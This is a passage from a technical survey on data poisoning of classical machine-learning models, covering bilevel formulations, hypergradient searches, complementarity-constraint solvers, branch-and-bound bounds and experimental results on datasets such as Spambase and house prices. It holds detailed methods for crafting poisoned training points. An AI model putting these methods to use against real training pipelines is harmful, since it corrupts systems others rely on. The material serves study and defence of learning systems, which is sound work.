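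The shortcut still worked fairly well on real data. Mei and Zhu altered the features of 1,600 wines so that only alcohol would seem to predict quality. Their search brought the SVM's weights to the target with an effort of 370, measured by the squared changes to the features. A simpler attack, which moved each wine's features to the nearest point where the target model had zero hinge loss, needed 515. We can't tell from this comparison how close 370 is to the minimum.

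Mei and Zhu's general method differentiates the learner's whole KKT system, including the equations $u_i\, g_i(w) = 0$. This requires inverting a matrix of derivatives. If a constraint is tight and its multiplier is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix is all zeros, so the matrix has no inverse. Two recent papers provide methods for such points.

#### One-sided derivatives

*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on intelligent transportation systems, where traffic models often have constraints. For example, a model that predicts the queue at a traffic light may have to respect limits on how long the light stays green. The attacker changes the training data slightly to bring the fitted model as close as possible to a target model.

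The method uses the *semi-derivative*, the rate at which the fitted model changes when the data move in one particular direction. It exists even at a kink, where the rates to the left and right differ. Computing it requires solving a small quadratic problem built from a second-order approximation of the learner's objective and first-order approximations of its tight constraints. Constraints with positive multipliers must stay tight, while those with zero multipliers may become slack. At each step, the attacker picks the permitted direction that moves the model towards the target fastest.

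Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a follower whose response is $|x|$ and a leader who maximises $x + 2|x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. The objective has no gradient at $x = 0$, but it rises by 3 per unit to the right and by 1 per unit to the left. The method moves right and reaches the global maximum of 3, whereas moving left would reach only 1.

The method provably converges to any attainable target under certain conditions, and it has been demonstrated in a simulated attack on an SVM that detects lane changes from vehicle trajectories. The conditions matter because semi-derivatives are zero where the response is flat, so they don't show which way to move. With the response $\max(x, 0)$, the target $w = 1$ is attainable, but at $x = -0.5$ the rate of change is zero in both directions.

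#### Smoothing the learner's problem

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) covers general bilevel problems with a convex lower level. The lower level may include inequality constraints, the hinge loss or a penalty on absolute values, and it may have several minimisers, or none for some of the leader's choices.

Adding a small squared penalty on the follower's variables to the lower-level objective makes the response unique, and replacing the loss with its *Moreau envelope* rounds off the corners. For the hinge loss with smoothing parameter $a$, the envelope is zero at margins above 1, curves upwards as the margin falls from 1 to $1 - a$, and continues as a straight line below that. With both changes, the response and its multipliers are unique and piecewise smooth.

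Some kinks remain, so the algorithm uses *gradient sampling*, which combines gradients from several random points near the current one to account for the slopes on both sides of a nearby kink. Solla and Royset prove that as the smoothing shrinks, any limit of the approximately stationary points is stationary for the original problem if the lower level satisfies regularity conditions near that limit. Earlier work required such conditions everywhere. Solla and Royset test the method on three problems from machine learning and transportation.

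In the SVM example, rounding the corner would remove one of the flat stretches. Between $-0.5$ and 1.5, the clean example could no longer cancel the poisoning point exactly, and the clean loss would rise slowly with $x$. A search that starts in this range could climb to the best attack. A search that starts below $-0.5$ would still stall, because the smoothed hinge loss is also flat at margins above 1.

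### Why solvers struggle with complementarity

The attacker can give the whole single-level problem to a standard solver, with the multipliers as variables, instead of tracking the learner's response. Each complementarity condition has the form $a \ge 0$, $b \ge 0$, $ab = 0$. For the SVM, for example, $a$ could be $\alpha_i$ and $b$ could be $u_i$. The permitted pairs $(a, b)$ form an L, with two half-lines that meet at the origin.

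Solvers usually rely on a regularity condition such as the *Mangasarian-Fromovitz* condition. The lecture *MPECs* (Nurkanović, 2025) explains that this condition requires the gradients of the equations to be linearly independent. It also requires a direction that keeps the equations satisfied to first order while moving strictly inside every tight inequality.

An L-shaped set fails this condition at every feasible point, as Flegel and Kanzow (2004) note in *On M-Stationary Points for Mathematical Programs with Equilibrium Constraints*. If $a > 0$ and $b = 0$, the equation $ab = 0$ does not let $b$ change, but moving strictly inside $b \ge 0$ requires $b$ to increase. If both are zero, the gradient of $ab$ is zero, so it cannot belong to a linearly independent set. The attacker's problem therefore fails the condition even when the learner's problem satisfies Slater's condition.

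One consequence is that the best solution may not satisfy the KKT conditions of the single-level problem. Nurkanović works through an example from Scheel and Scholtes:

$$\min_{a,\,b,\,c} \; a + b - c \quad \text{subject to} \quad c \le 4a, \quad c \le 4b, \quad a, b \ge 0, \quad ab = 0 .$$

Either $a$ or $b$ must be zero, so $c$ cannot be positive and the objective cannot be negative. The origin is therefore the global minimum. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the multipliers of the constraints on $c$. Stationarity in $c$ requires $\mu_1 + \mu_2 = 1$, but stationarity in $a$ and $b$ requires each multiplier to be at most $1/4$. No multipliers satisfy these conditions, so a solver that tests for KKT points would reject this minimum.

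### Weaker kinds of stationarity

Researchers have responded by weakening the test. Scheel and Scholtes compared several versions in *Mathematical Programs with Complementarity Constraints* (2000). All of them drop the equation $ab = 0$ from the stationarity condition and use only the multipliers $\nu_a$ and $\nu_b$ of $a \ge 0$ and $b \ge 0$. If only one member of a pair is zero, its multiplier may have either sign. The versions differ in what they require when both members are zero:

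- **Weak stationarity** puts no restriction on the signs.
- **Clarke (C-) stationarity** requires $\nu_a \nu_b \ge 0$, so the two may not have opposite signs.
- **Mordukhovich (M-) stationarity** requires both to be positive or at least one to be zero.
- **Strong (S-) stationarity** requires both to be non-negative, and is equivalent to the ordinary KKT conditions.

Each version implies the ones above it. For the SVM, both members of a pair are zero when an example lies exactly on the margin and its $\alpha_i$ is 0 or 1. This happens at the best attack in the example above, where the poisoning point has $\alpha = 1$ and no hinge loss, so the differences between the versions can matter at the attacker's optimum.

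Scheel and Scholtes proved that a local minimum is strongly stationary if the gradients of the tight constraints, leaving out $ab = 0$, are linearly independent. Their example above has four tight constraints on three variables, so the result does not apply. In that example, the origin is M-stationary but not strongly stationary, as Wang and Biegler (2026) show in *Piecewise M-Stationarity and Convergence of a Bounding Algorithm for Mathematical Programs*.

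Points that are not local minima can also pass the weaker tests. If the objective is to minimise $(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$, the origin is C-stationary, with both multipliers equal to $-2$. Increasing either variable alone to 1 would reduce the objective from 2 to 1, as Nurkanović (2025) shows in a second lecture, *Numerical methods for mathematical programs with complementarity constraints*. For $(a-1)^2 + b^2$, the origin is even M-stationary, with multipliers $-2$ and 0, although increasing $a$ to 1 would reduce the objective from 1 to 0.

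Wang and Biegler propose a test that rejects such points. For every pair in which both members are zero, the test holds one at zero and lets the other increase. With $k$ such pairs, the possible choices give $2^k$ ordinary problems, or branches. A point is *piecewise M-stationary* if every branch has multipliers that satisfy both its own KKT conditions and the M-stationarity rule. Under a mild regularity condition, this holds exactly when no permitted direction improves the objective to first order. A strongly stationary point always passes because the same multipliers work for every branch. For other points, checking all the branches can take a lot of computation, and Wang and Biegler give a way to shorten the test.

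### Relaxing the complementarity conditions

In 2001, Scholtes proposed replacing $ab = 0$ with $ab \le t$ for some positive $t$. This turns the L shape into a region with an interior, which standard solvers can handle. The attacker solves the relaxed problem, reduces $t$, and solves again from the previous solution. Nurkanović recommends starting at about $t = 1$ in well-scaled problems and multiplying $t$ by 0.1 or 0.2 each time.

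The relaxation can also give the search a slope where there was none. In the example with the response $\max(x, 0)$, the follower's KKT conditions are $w = u_1 + u_2$, $u_1 w = 0$ and $u_2 (w - x) = 0$, plus its constraints and the sign conditions. With $t = 0.1$ in place of both zeros, the largest permitted $w$ at $x = -0.5$ is about 0.38, and it rises with $x$ at a slope of about 0.07. The only local maximum of the relaxed problem is at $x = 1$. If the attacker starts with $t = 0.001$, the slope is only about 0.002, which a solver with loose tolerances might treat as zero. For the SVM, the relaxation similarly allows a point with a margin above 1 to keep a small positive $\alpha_i$, and so a small influence.

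The relaxed weights differ from those the learner would fit. At $x = -0.5$, the relaxed weight is 0.38 but the learner returns 0, so the attacker has to retrain the model to measure the damage.

In general, the method has a weak guarantee. As $t$ shrinks, the solutions of the relaxed problems converge to a C-stationary point, under a version of the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition adapted to complementarity. Some later relaxations converge to M-stationary points, but only if the solver solves each relaxed problem exactly. Nurkanović reports that with the small errors real solvers make, several of these later relaxations guarantee only weak stationarity, while Scholtes's method still reaches C-stationary points. Lämmel and Shikhman (2025) report in *On stability of the Scholtes regularization for mathematical programs with complementarity constraints* that Scholtes's method has also done better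 in numerical comparisons.

Lämmel and Shikhman also found that the relaxed problem can have several KKT points, or a whole continuum of them, near a single minimum of the original problem. Saddle points of the relaxed problem can also converge to a minimum of the original, so a solver that checks second derivatives and rejects saddle points could reject a sequence that converges to that minimum. They prove that these irregularities disappear if the multipliers are also non-zero for pairs with only one member at zero.

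### Yes-or-no variables and large constants

Another approach handles the either-or choice directly. For each condition $u_i\,\alpha_i = 0$, introduce a variable $s_i$ that must be 0 or 1, and require

$$u_i \le M s_i, \qquad \alpha_i \le 1 - s_i ,$$

where $M$ is a large constant. If $s_i = 0$, then $u_i$ must be zero. If $s_i = 1$, then $\alpha_i$ must be zero and $u_i$ can be anything up to $M$. The condition $v_i(1 - \alpha_i) = 0$ works the same way. A mixed-integer solver can then search all the combinations systematically, and it does not stop at a flat stretch because it compares attacks across the whole permitted set. If the attacker chooses features, the products of features and weights are still there. If the attacker only flips labels, every remaining product can also become linear, which makes exact certificates possible.

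The constant $M$ must be at least as large as the multiplier in every solution worth keeping. If the SVM example is modelled with $M = 1$ as the limit on the clean example's hinge loss $v_i$, the model excludes every attack that raises this loss above 1. Even a perfect solver would then make the learner look safer than it is, by returning $x = 2$ as the global optimum with a loss of 1 and an optimality gap of zero, although the attack at $x = 2.41$ achieves a loss of 1.83.

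A very large $M$ causes numerical trouble because solvers accept values of $s_i$ that are only close to whole numbers. If the tolerance is $10^{-5}$ and $M = 10^6$, a value of $s_i$ that counts as zero still allows $u_i$ to be as large as 10, so the either-or condition no longer holds. A large $M$ also weakens the bounds that the solver uses to rule out combinations, so the search takes longer.

This difficulty can't be avoided in general. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2020), whom Sabanayagam and colleagues cite, showed that even checking whether a given constant is large enough is computationally hard for linear bilevel problems.

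The SVM is a fortunate exception, because its dual variables have known limits. Since no $\alpha_j$ exceeds 1, the formula for the weights gives

$$|w^\top x_i| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_j |x_i^\top x_j| .$$

Sabanayagam and colleagues use this bound to set the constants. The excess margin $u_i$ is at most the right-hand side minus 1, and the hinge loss $v_i$ is at most the right-hand side plus 1. In the example, the limit on the clean example's loss is 13 when $x = 4$, the largest permitted value. This is far above 1.83, but it excludes no attack. If nobody can bound a constrained learner's multipliers in advance, the solver's proof of optimality depends on a guess for $M$.

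## How do local search methods find strong attacks, and how well do they do?

The attacker can use the learner's optimality conditions in two kinds of local search. In the first, the attacker differentiates the conditions to find how the fitted weights change when a poisoning point moves, then moves the points in the direction that increases the damage. In the second, the attacker gives a nonlinear solver the poisoning points and the weights as one set of variables, with the conditions as constraints.

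### The hypergradient

The damage depends on the poisoning points only through the fitted weights, so the attacker needs the derivative of $A(w^*(P))$ with respect to $P$. This derivative is the *hypergradient*. There is usually no formula for $w^*(P)$, but if the learner has no constraints, the fitted weights satisfy

$$\nabla_w L(D_0 \cup P,\; w^*(P)) = 0$$

for every $P$. Let $H$ be the *Hessian* of the training objective, which is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. Let $B$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\nabla_w L$ with respect to the poisoning features, with the weights held fixed. The implicit function theorem states that if these derivatives are continuous and $H$ is invertible, the fitted weights are a differentiable function of $P$. Since the left-hand side above stays at zero as $P$ changes, its total derivative is also zero:

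$$B + H\,\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial P} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial P} = -H^{-1}B .$$

Moving the points disturbs the learner's gradient by $B$, and $-H^{-1}B$ is the change in the weights that brings the gradient back to zero. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_P\, A(w^*(P)) = -B^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla A(w^*) .$$

For ridge regression and regularised logistic regression, $H$ is always invertible, because strong convexity makes every eigenvalue at least $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is tiny, some eigenvalues may be tiny too, and moving the points slightly can then change the weights a lot.

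In practice, the attacker solves the linear system $Hv = \nabla A(w^*)$ for a vector $v$ instead of computing the inverse. One solution serves all the poisoning points. For ridge regression, a poisoning point with features $x$, label $y$ and residual $r = w^{*\top}x - y$ has the derivatives

$$\nabla_x A = -r\,v - (v^\top x)\,w^*, \qquad \frac{\partial A}{\partial y} = v^\top x .$$

With one feature and $\lambda = 0$, the first formula reproduces the derivative in the three-point example, where $v = 6(w - \frac13)/(3 + x^2)$.

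The search repeats four steps:

1. **Refit.** Train the model on the clean data and the current poisoning points.
2. **Differentiate.** Solve for $v$ and compute the hypergradient.
3. **Step.** Move the points a short way along the hypergradient.
4. **Project.** Return any point that has left the permitted set to the nearest permitted position, for example by setting a pixel value of 1.2 back to 1.

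The loop ends when the damage stops rising. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) explains that the attacker can run it on one point at a time, on small batches or on all the points together. In the first two cases, the finished points join the training data and influence where the attacker places later ones.

The linear system limits how large a model the method can attack. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), the time to solve it grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which makes the method infeasible for deep networks. For 784 weights, the cube is about 480 million, which a laptop can handle. For a million weights, it is $10^{18}$, and $H$ alone has $10^{12}$ entries. Attacks on neural networks therefore approximate the hypergradient, for instance by differentiating through the steps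 of training.

### Gradient attacks on real data

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this kind of search against the SVM in 2012. The SVM's conditions include inequalities, so they assumed that a small enough step does not move any training example onto or off the margin. Then only the dual variables of examples exactly on the margin can adjust, and the others stay at their limits. Solving a linear system again gives the response. In the one-feature SVM example, this method gives the correct rate of $1/9$ at $x = 3$, where the shortcut of fixing every dual variable fails.

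Their main experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, such as sevens and ones. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images and measured its error on 500 others during the search. A single poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search started from a real image with the wrong label, so the label accounts for part of the increase.

#### Mei and Zhu's search for a target model

Mei and Zhu applied the method to every altered feature in the dataset at once. Their attacker minimises the distance to a target model plus a penalty on the changes, so the gradient has two parts. One moves the fitted weights towards the target, and the other pulls the data back towards their original values. The step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at step $t$. (The printed update adds the gradient, but a minimising attacker has to subtract it.)

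Mei and Zhu tested the attack on logistic regression with Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 e-mails, each described by 57 numbers such as word frequencies. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which helps to identify spam. They obtained a target model by setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every message and training on the result. That altered dataset is itself a successful attack, with an effort of 390, but the search reached the target with an effort of 232 by lowering the frequency of "credit" in spam and raising it in legitimate mail.

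The least possible effort is therefore at most 232, but the experiment gives no lower limit. The experiment also let the attacker alter every message in the training set, which few real attackers could do. Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders could use such attacks to learn which examples an attacker would change most, and have analysts check those first.

#### Regression and the choice of starting point

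Jagielski and colleagues extended the method to regression in 2018. Their models predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices, using 1,400 records from each dataset. The attacker's added points made up 4% to 20% of the training data. The search adjusted one point at a time, using a line search to set each step's length and refitting the model as it went.

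Jagielski and colleagues' baseline adapted Xiao and colleagues' earlier attack on classifiers. It copies random training examples, replaces each label $y$ (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) with $1 - y$, and optimises only the features. They varied three parts of this design. They rounded the starting labels to 0 or 1, optimised the labels along with the features, and replaced the attacker's objective, a regularised loss on the clean training data, with the loss on a separate validation set.

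The table shows the resulting mean squared error for house prices under LASSO, which is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

| Starting labels | What the search changes | Attacker's objective | 12% poisoned | 16% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ | Features | Training loss | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| $1-y$, rounded | Features | Training loss | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
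| $1-y$ | Features and labels | Training loss | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| $1-y$, rounded | Features and labels | Training loss | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | Features and labels | Validation loss | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |

The third and fourth rows come from the same optimisation problem, and only the starting labels differ. At 20% poisoning, one start leads to more than three times the error of the other, which is strong evidence that the weaker search stopped far from the best attack.

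The second and fourth rows are identical, so allowing the labels to change made no difference when they started at 0 or 1. This fits with least squares, where at least one optimal choice of labels always puts each label at an end of its range.

The validation objective gave by far the strongest attack on this dataset, but the choice of objective mattered much less elsewhere. For LASSO on the loan data, the validation objective raised the error by only 17.5%. The error of 0.369 is the same at all three poisoning rates, and the results don't show whether the extra points could do no further harm or the search failed to use them.

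Across the datasets, the best attacks raised the error to up to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. On the warfarin data, LASSO's predicted dose changed by more than 75% for half the patients at 8% poisoning, and by more than 139% at 20% poisoning.

#### Cheaper attacks and less informed attackers

The gradient searches took about 337 seconds for ridge regression on the house prices. The cruder attack, which pushes random points to the ends of the range, took about a tenth of a second. For LASSO on the loan data, it also did 11% more damage than the best gradient attack. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) likewise reports that, under some conditions, an attacker can poison linear classifiers without the heavy bilevel computation.

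Jagielski and colleagues also tested attackers who did not have the real training set and computed their points from a substitute. On house price data, these attackers caused 48% of the error that a fully informed attacker caused for ridge regression, but 78% more error than the informed attacker for LASSO. The informed attacker could have chosen the same points, so its search on LASSO probably missed the global optimum, unless its objective was a poor guide to the test error.

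These attacks also depend on the attacker modelling the learner correctly. Jagielski and colleagues designed a defence called TRIM, which alternates between fitting the model and selecting the points with the smallest residuals for the next fit. In most of their experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. But the attacker had optimised the poisoning points against an ordinary learner, so the experiments don't measure how well TRIM would work against an attacker who expected it.

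### Giving the whole problem to a solver

A nonlinear solver works on the single-level problem directly. Let $\mu$ be the vector of multipliers for the learner's gradient equations. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(P, w, \mu) = A(w) - \mu^\top \nabla_w L(D_0 \cup P, w) .$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $H\mu = \nabla A(w)$, so $\mu$ is the vector $v$ from the hypergradient. Setting its derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives $B^\top \mu = 0$, which means the hypergradient is zero. The two methods therefore have the same stationary points where no feature is at its limit.

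The hypergradient loop refits the model at every step, so the attacker can stop at any time with a working attack. A solver applied to the single-level reformulation may not produce a working attack if it stops early, but it can use second derivatives of the whole problem to choose longer steps in better directions.

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, by Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, applied this approach to regression. It first circulated in 2021 and appeared in a book in 2026. Şuvak and colleagues optimised all the poisoning points at once, and also tried an iterative version meant to make poor local optima less likely. In the iterative version, the solver optimises one batch of points, fixes it in the training data, and moves on to the next. According to Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, these attacks were stronger than the earlier gradient attacks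 in almost all cases.

#### Why it helps to revisit earlier points

The iterative version places the first batch before the later ones exist. The three-point least-squares example shows what this can cost. Suppose the attacker may now add two points with label 1 instead of one. The fitted weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + x_1 + x_2}{3 + x_1^2 + x_2^2} .$$

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Fitted weight | Clean loss |
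|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first point, then best second point | −3 | −2 | −0.250 | 1.688 |
| The same, then $x_1$ optimised again | −1.83 | −2 | −0.273 | 1.771 |
| Both points optimised together | −1.82 | −1.82 | −0.274 | 1.774 |

The first point is in the best position for a single point, but it is too far out once the second is added. The attack in the first row therefore falls short of the optimum, even though each individual step is globally optimal. Re-optimising the first point once recovers almost all of the difference.

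Guedes-Ayala and colleagues build their search on this idea. They place all the poisoning points at the start and then revisit them batch by batch. The search accepts a new batch only if it increases the damage, so revisiting can't weaken the attack.

They compared the two searches on house prices and healthcare data, with 300 training examples and ten random splits. The poisoning rates ranged from 4% to 20% of the training set, or 12 to 60 points. With five categorical features, revisiting raised the mean squared error on the house prices by 5.90% at the 4% rate, 7.79% at 8% and 2.43% at 20%. On the healthcare data the increase never exceeded 0.73%, probably because that dataset has only three numerical features to optimise.

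The 7.79% gain shows that at least some of the earlier attacks were not global optima, since the stronger attacks use the same number of points and obey the same limits. The revised search is also local, and Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they don't know how close their attacks come to the best possible.

The advantage of revisiting shrinks as regularisation gets stronger. When regularisation is weak, the advantage grows as the batches get smaller. This makes sense, because the older method fixes many points early when batches are small, and weak regularisation lets each point move the weights further.

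#### Changing categories

Şuvak and colleagues optimised only numerical features, so categorical features such as a house's neighbourhood stayed the same throughout the search. They had also tried treating each category's 0–1 variables as continuous and rounding them afterwards, but this brought no improvement.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues added a simple method for changing the categorical features of the poisoning points. For each point, they build two candidates. One uses the category with the largest weight in every categorical feature, which raises the model's prediction as far as possible. The other uses the categories with the smallest weights, which lowers it as far as possible. They choose the candidate whose prediction is further from the point's label, keep it if the damage rises, and refit the ridge regression. After going through all the points, they optimise the numerical features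 again, and one round was enough in their tests.

The table shows how much higher the training error was with each method than with the older batch method, when all the categorical features were used. The house data have 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, and the healthcare data have 3 numerical and 38 categorical features.

| Poisoning rate | Houses: revisiting | Houses: revisiting and changing categories | Healthcare: revisiting | Healthcare: revisiting and changing categories |
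|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.79% | 6.86% | 0.03% | 4.17% |
| 8% | 5.98% | 8.81% | 0.03% | 2.69% |
| 12% | 4.69% | 7.19% | 0.02% | 1.69% |
| 16% | 3.03% | 6.43% | 0.02% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 1.68% | 4.88% | 0.01% | 0.89% |

The two methods were tested in separate experiments with slightly different baselines, so the difference between their results is only a rough measure of what changing categories adds. On the healthcare data, changing categories clearly accounts for nearly all of the gain. On unseen test data, the combined method raised the error by 4.0% to 6.0% for houses and 1.2% to 3.6% for healthcare.

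These gains are weaker evidence about local optima than the gains from revisiting alone. An attacker who can change categories has more options, so this method could outperform even a global optimum of the numerical problem.

The combined search took 35% to 48% longer than the older method on the full house data. The main experiments chose the regularisation constant by cross-validation on clean data. With a weaker constant of 0.1, the combined search's advantage on the house training data was much larger, from 22% at the lowest poisoning rate to 36% at the highest. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on how the learner sets the constant.

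### Attacks on logistic regression

In 2026, Moreira Costa and colleagues tested local attacks on logistic regression using eight public datasets. They trained on 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest, with five random partitions and five starting points for each attack. They split the poisoning points evenly between the two labels and used the solver to choose their features. The table gives the average fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker adds poisoning points equal in number to 5% or 20% of the clean training set.

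| Dataset | What the model predicts | Fall at 5% | Fall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | Whether a banknote is counterfeit | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Spambase | Whether an e-mail is spam | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| College | Type of university | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| fgl | Whether glass came from a window | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Biopsy | Whether a breast tumour is malignant | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Ionosphere | Quality of a radar return | 2.7 | 9.9 |
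| OJ | Which brand of orange juice a customer buys | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Smarket | Whether the S&P 500 index rises | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Without any attack, the stock-market model was right 51.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, so its small fall in accuracy is not a sign of robustness. For the other datasets, Moreira Costa and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls more easily when the clean model's scores lie close to the decision boundary, or when its weights are more sensitive to new points. They did not test either explanation.

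Computing an attack from all five starts took less than a second on average for every dataset except Spambase, where it took between 8 and 68 seconds. Some of the poisoning points may be impossible in reality, because the solver could choose any value between 0 and 1 for each scaled feature, including fractional values of scores that are always whole numbers. On the other hand, an attacker who could also choose the labels might do more damage than these attacks did.

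#### Why the loss can rise while accuracy stays flat

On Spambase, quadrupling the number of poisoning points lowered accuracy by less than one further percentage point, but it raised the attacker's objective, the total logistic loss on the clean training data, from about 908 to 998. Averaged over the roughly 1,380 training messages, the loss rose from 0.66 to 0.72. A model that gave every message a 50% chance of being spam would have an average loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the larger attack made the model's probabilities worse, on average, than this uninformative guess.

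Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls, whereas the loss also depends on its distance from the boundary. If an attack reduces an example's margin from 3 to 0.5, its loss rises from 0.05 to 0.47, but the model still classifies it correctly. If the margin falls from −1 to −3, the loss rises from 1.31 to 3.05, but the model was already misclassifying the example. The attacker also maximises the loss on the training data, while accuracy is measured on test data, and a higher training loss need not mean lower test accuracy.

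Accuracy can also understate a model's failure when one class is larger than the other. About 61% of the messages in Spambase are legitimate, so a filter that never flags anything is still right 61% of the time. Moreira Costa and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the true classes. On Spambase, it was close to zero once the attacker added 10% or more poisoned data.

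A local search that relies on gradients can't directly maximise the number of mistakes a model makes. That number stays constant under most small changes to the weights and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can maximise the logistic loss instead, because its gradient can guide the search, but the attack that maximises this loss need not be the one that causes the most mistakes.

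## Can an attack with continuous features be proved the worst possible?

An attack with continuous features can be proved the worst possible for some small or specially structured problems, but nobody has yet done this for a realistic attack on ridge or logistic regression. A proof needs a *dual bound*, which is a proven upper limit on the damage any permitted attack can do. The damage done by the best attack found is the *primal bound*. The optimality gap is the difference between the two bounds, given here as a percentage of the primal bound. If the gap is zero, the attack is globally optimal. Local search supplies only the primal bound, so it cannot prove that an attack is the worst possible.

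### Attacks with a formula

The attack on the Lake Mendota record by Mei and Zhu comes with its own proof. In least squares, the fitted slope is a weighted sum of the labels, $\sum_i a_i y_i$, where the weights $a_i$ depend only on the features. An attacker who wants to shift the slope by $s$ must choose label changes $\delta_i$ with $\sum_i a_i \delta_i = s$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$s^2 \;\le\; \sum_i a_i^2 \; \sum_i \delta_i^2 ,$$

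so no attack can succeed with a total squared change below $s^2 / \sum_i a_i^2$. The attack $\delta_i = s\,a_i / \sum_j a_j^2$ needs exactly that much. For 101 yearly values with a slope of $-0.1$ days per year, it adds 0.1 days for each year after 1950 and subtracts 0.1 days for each year before, so no value changes by more than five days.

If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the matching inequality is $|s| \le \max_i |a_i| \sum_i |\delta_i|$. The smallest attack by this measure puts the whole change on a year with the greatest influence, at one end of the record. Both attacks are provably optimal for their own measures of effort. Flattening the trend by changing only the year 2000 means adding about 172 frozen days to that year, which any analyst would notice.

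Mei and Zhu also said that their attack on an SVM's features was a convex problem, which would have made every local optimum a global one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, report that Mei and Zhu later told them this was incorrect.

Formulas for attacks on features are rarer. Li, Lai and Cui, in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, found one for an attacker who adds a single point $(x, y)$ to a least-squares problem and wants to push one chosen weight as far as possible. The length of the vector $(x, y)$ may not exceed a budget $\eta$. Let $w_0$ be the weights fitted to the clean data and $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}$, where the rows of $X$ are the clean inputs. The new fit is

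$$w^* = w_0 + \frac{A x\,(y - x^\top w_0)}{1 + x^\top A x} .$$

Each weight therefore changes by a ratio of two quadratic functions of $(x, y)$. The ratio is not convex, but a change of variables turns the problem into minimising one quadratic function under one quadratic constraint. The best dual bound for such a problem always equals the optimum, even without convexity. The KKT conditions lead to a matrix with exactly one negative and one positive eigenvalue. The lowest and highest values the weight can reach are its clean value plus $\eta^2$ times the negative and positive eigenvalues, respectively.

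The formula applies to the example with the clean points $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ if the attacker may also choose the label. A budget of $\eta^2 = 10$ is just enough for the earlier best attack, $(-3, 1)$, which lowers the weight to $-0.17$. According to the formula, a point near $(-1.55, 2.76)$ lowers it to $-0.61$, and no point of the same length lowers it further.

Such a point may look like an outlier. Li and colleagues show that the attacker can replace it with $K$ copies, each divided by $\sqrt{K}$, without changing the fit. They demonstrate this with 16 copies on a dataset of stock-market returns.

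They also study an attacker who wants to change one weight while disturbing the others as little as possible. The objective then contains fourth powers, and they use a method due to Lasserre, which solves a sequence of convex problems whose bounds approach the true optimum. In their experiments a very short sequence was enough. The method searches for a proof that some expression is a sum of squares and therefore cannot be negative. The original three-point example, with the label fixed at 1, has a proof like this that fits on one line:

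$$w + \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{(x+3)^2}{6\,(3+x^2)} \ge 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} - w = \frac{(x-1)^2}{2\,(3+x^2)} \ge 0 .$$

The weight therefore lies between $-1/6$ and $1/2$. The clean loss is $\frac23 + 3(w - \frac13)^2$, so it is highest at $w = -1/6$, which requires $x = -3$.

The guarantee does not hold for a stronger attacker who can add any rank-one matrix (one whose rows are all multiples of the same row) to the whole table of features. In that case, Li and colleagues prove only that their algorithm converges to a critical point.

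### Branch and bound

When no formula for the ceiling is available, a solver can compute one by *spatial branch and bound*. This method divides the permitted set into boxes and computes a ceiling on the damage within each. It discards every box whose ceiling is below the damage of an attack already found, and divides the remaining boxes further.

The three-point example illustrates this with a very crude ceiling. The fitted weight is $w = (1+x)/(3+x^2)$. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately over a range of $x$ gives a range for $w$, and the endpoint farther from $1/3$ gives a ceiling on the clean loss. The table shows the ceiling on the excess loss, which is the clean loss minus its value without an attack, $2/3$. The attack at $x = -3$ has an excess loss of 0.75.

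| Range of $x$ | Range computed for $w$ | Ceiling on the loss above $2/3$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.158 to 0.714 | 0.435 | Discard |
| 1 to 2 | 0.286 to 0.750 | 0.521 | Discard |
| 0 to 1 | 0.250 to 0.667 | 0.333 | Discard |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 0.333 | 0.333 | Discard |
| −2 to −1 | −0.250 to 0 | 1.021 | Divide |
| −4 to −2 | −0.429 to −0.053 | 1.741 | Divide |

Three simple calculations rule out the whole positive half of the range, including the poor local optima at $x = 1$ and $x = 4$. The ceilings are loose because they combine the most extreme numerator with the most extreme denominator, which occur at different values of $x$. They tighten as the pieces shrink. With pieces of width $1/8$, the ceiling on the clean loss is 1.450, which is 2.3% above the 1.417 that the best attack reaches. With pieces of width $1/16$, the gap is 1.1%. This crude ceiling never fully closes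 the gap around $x = -3$, so a solver stops once the gap is below a set tolerance.

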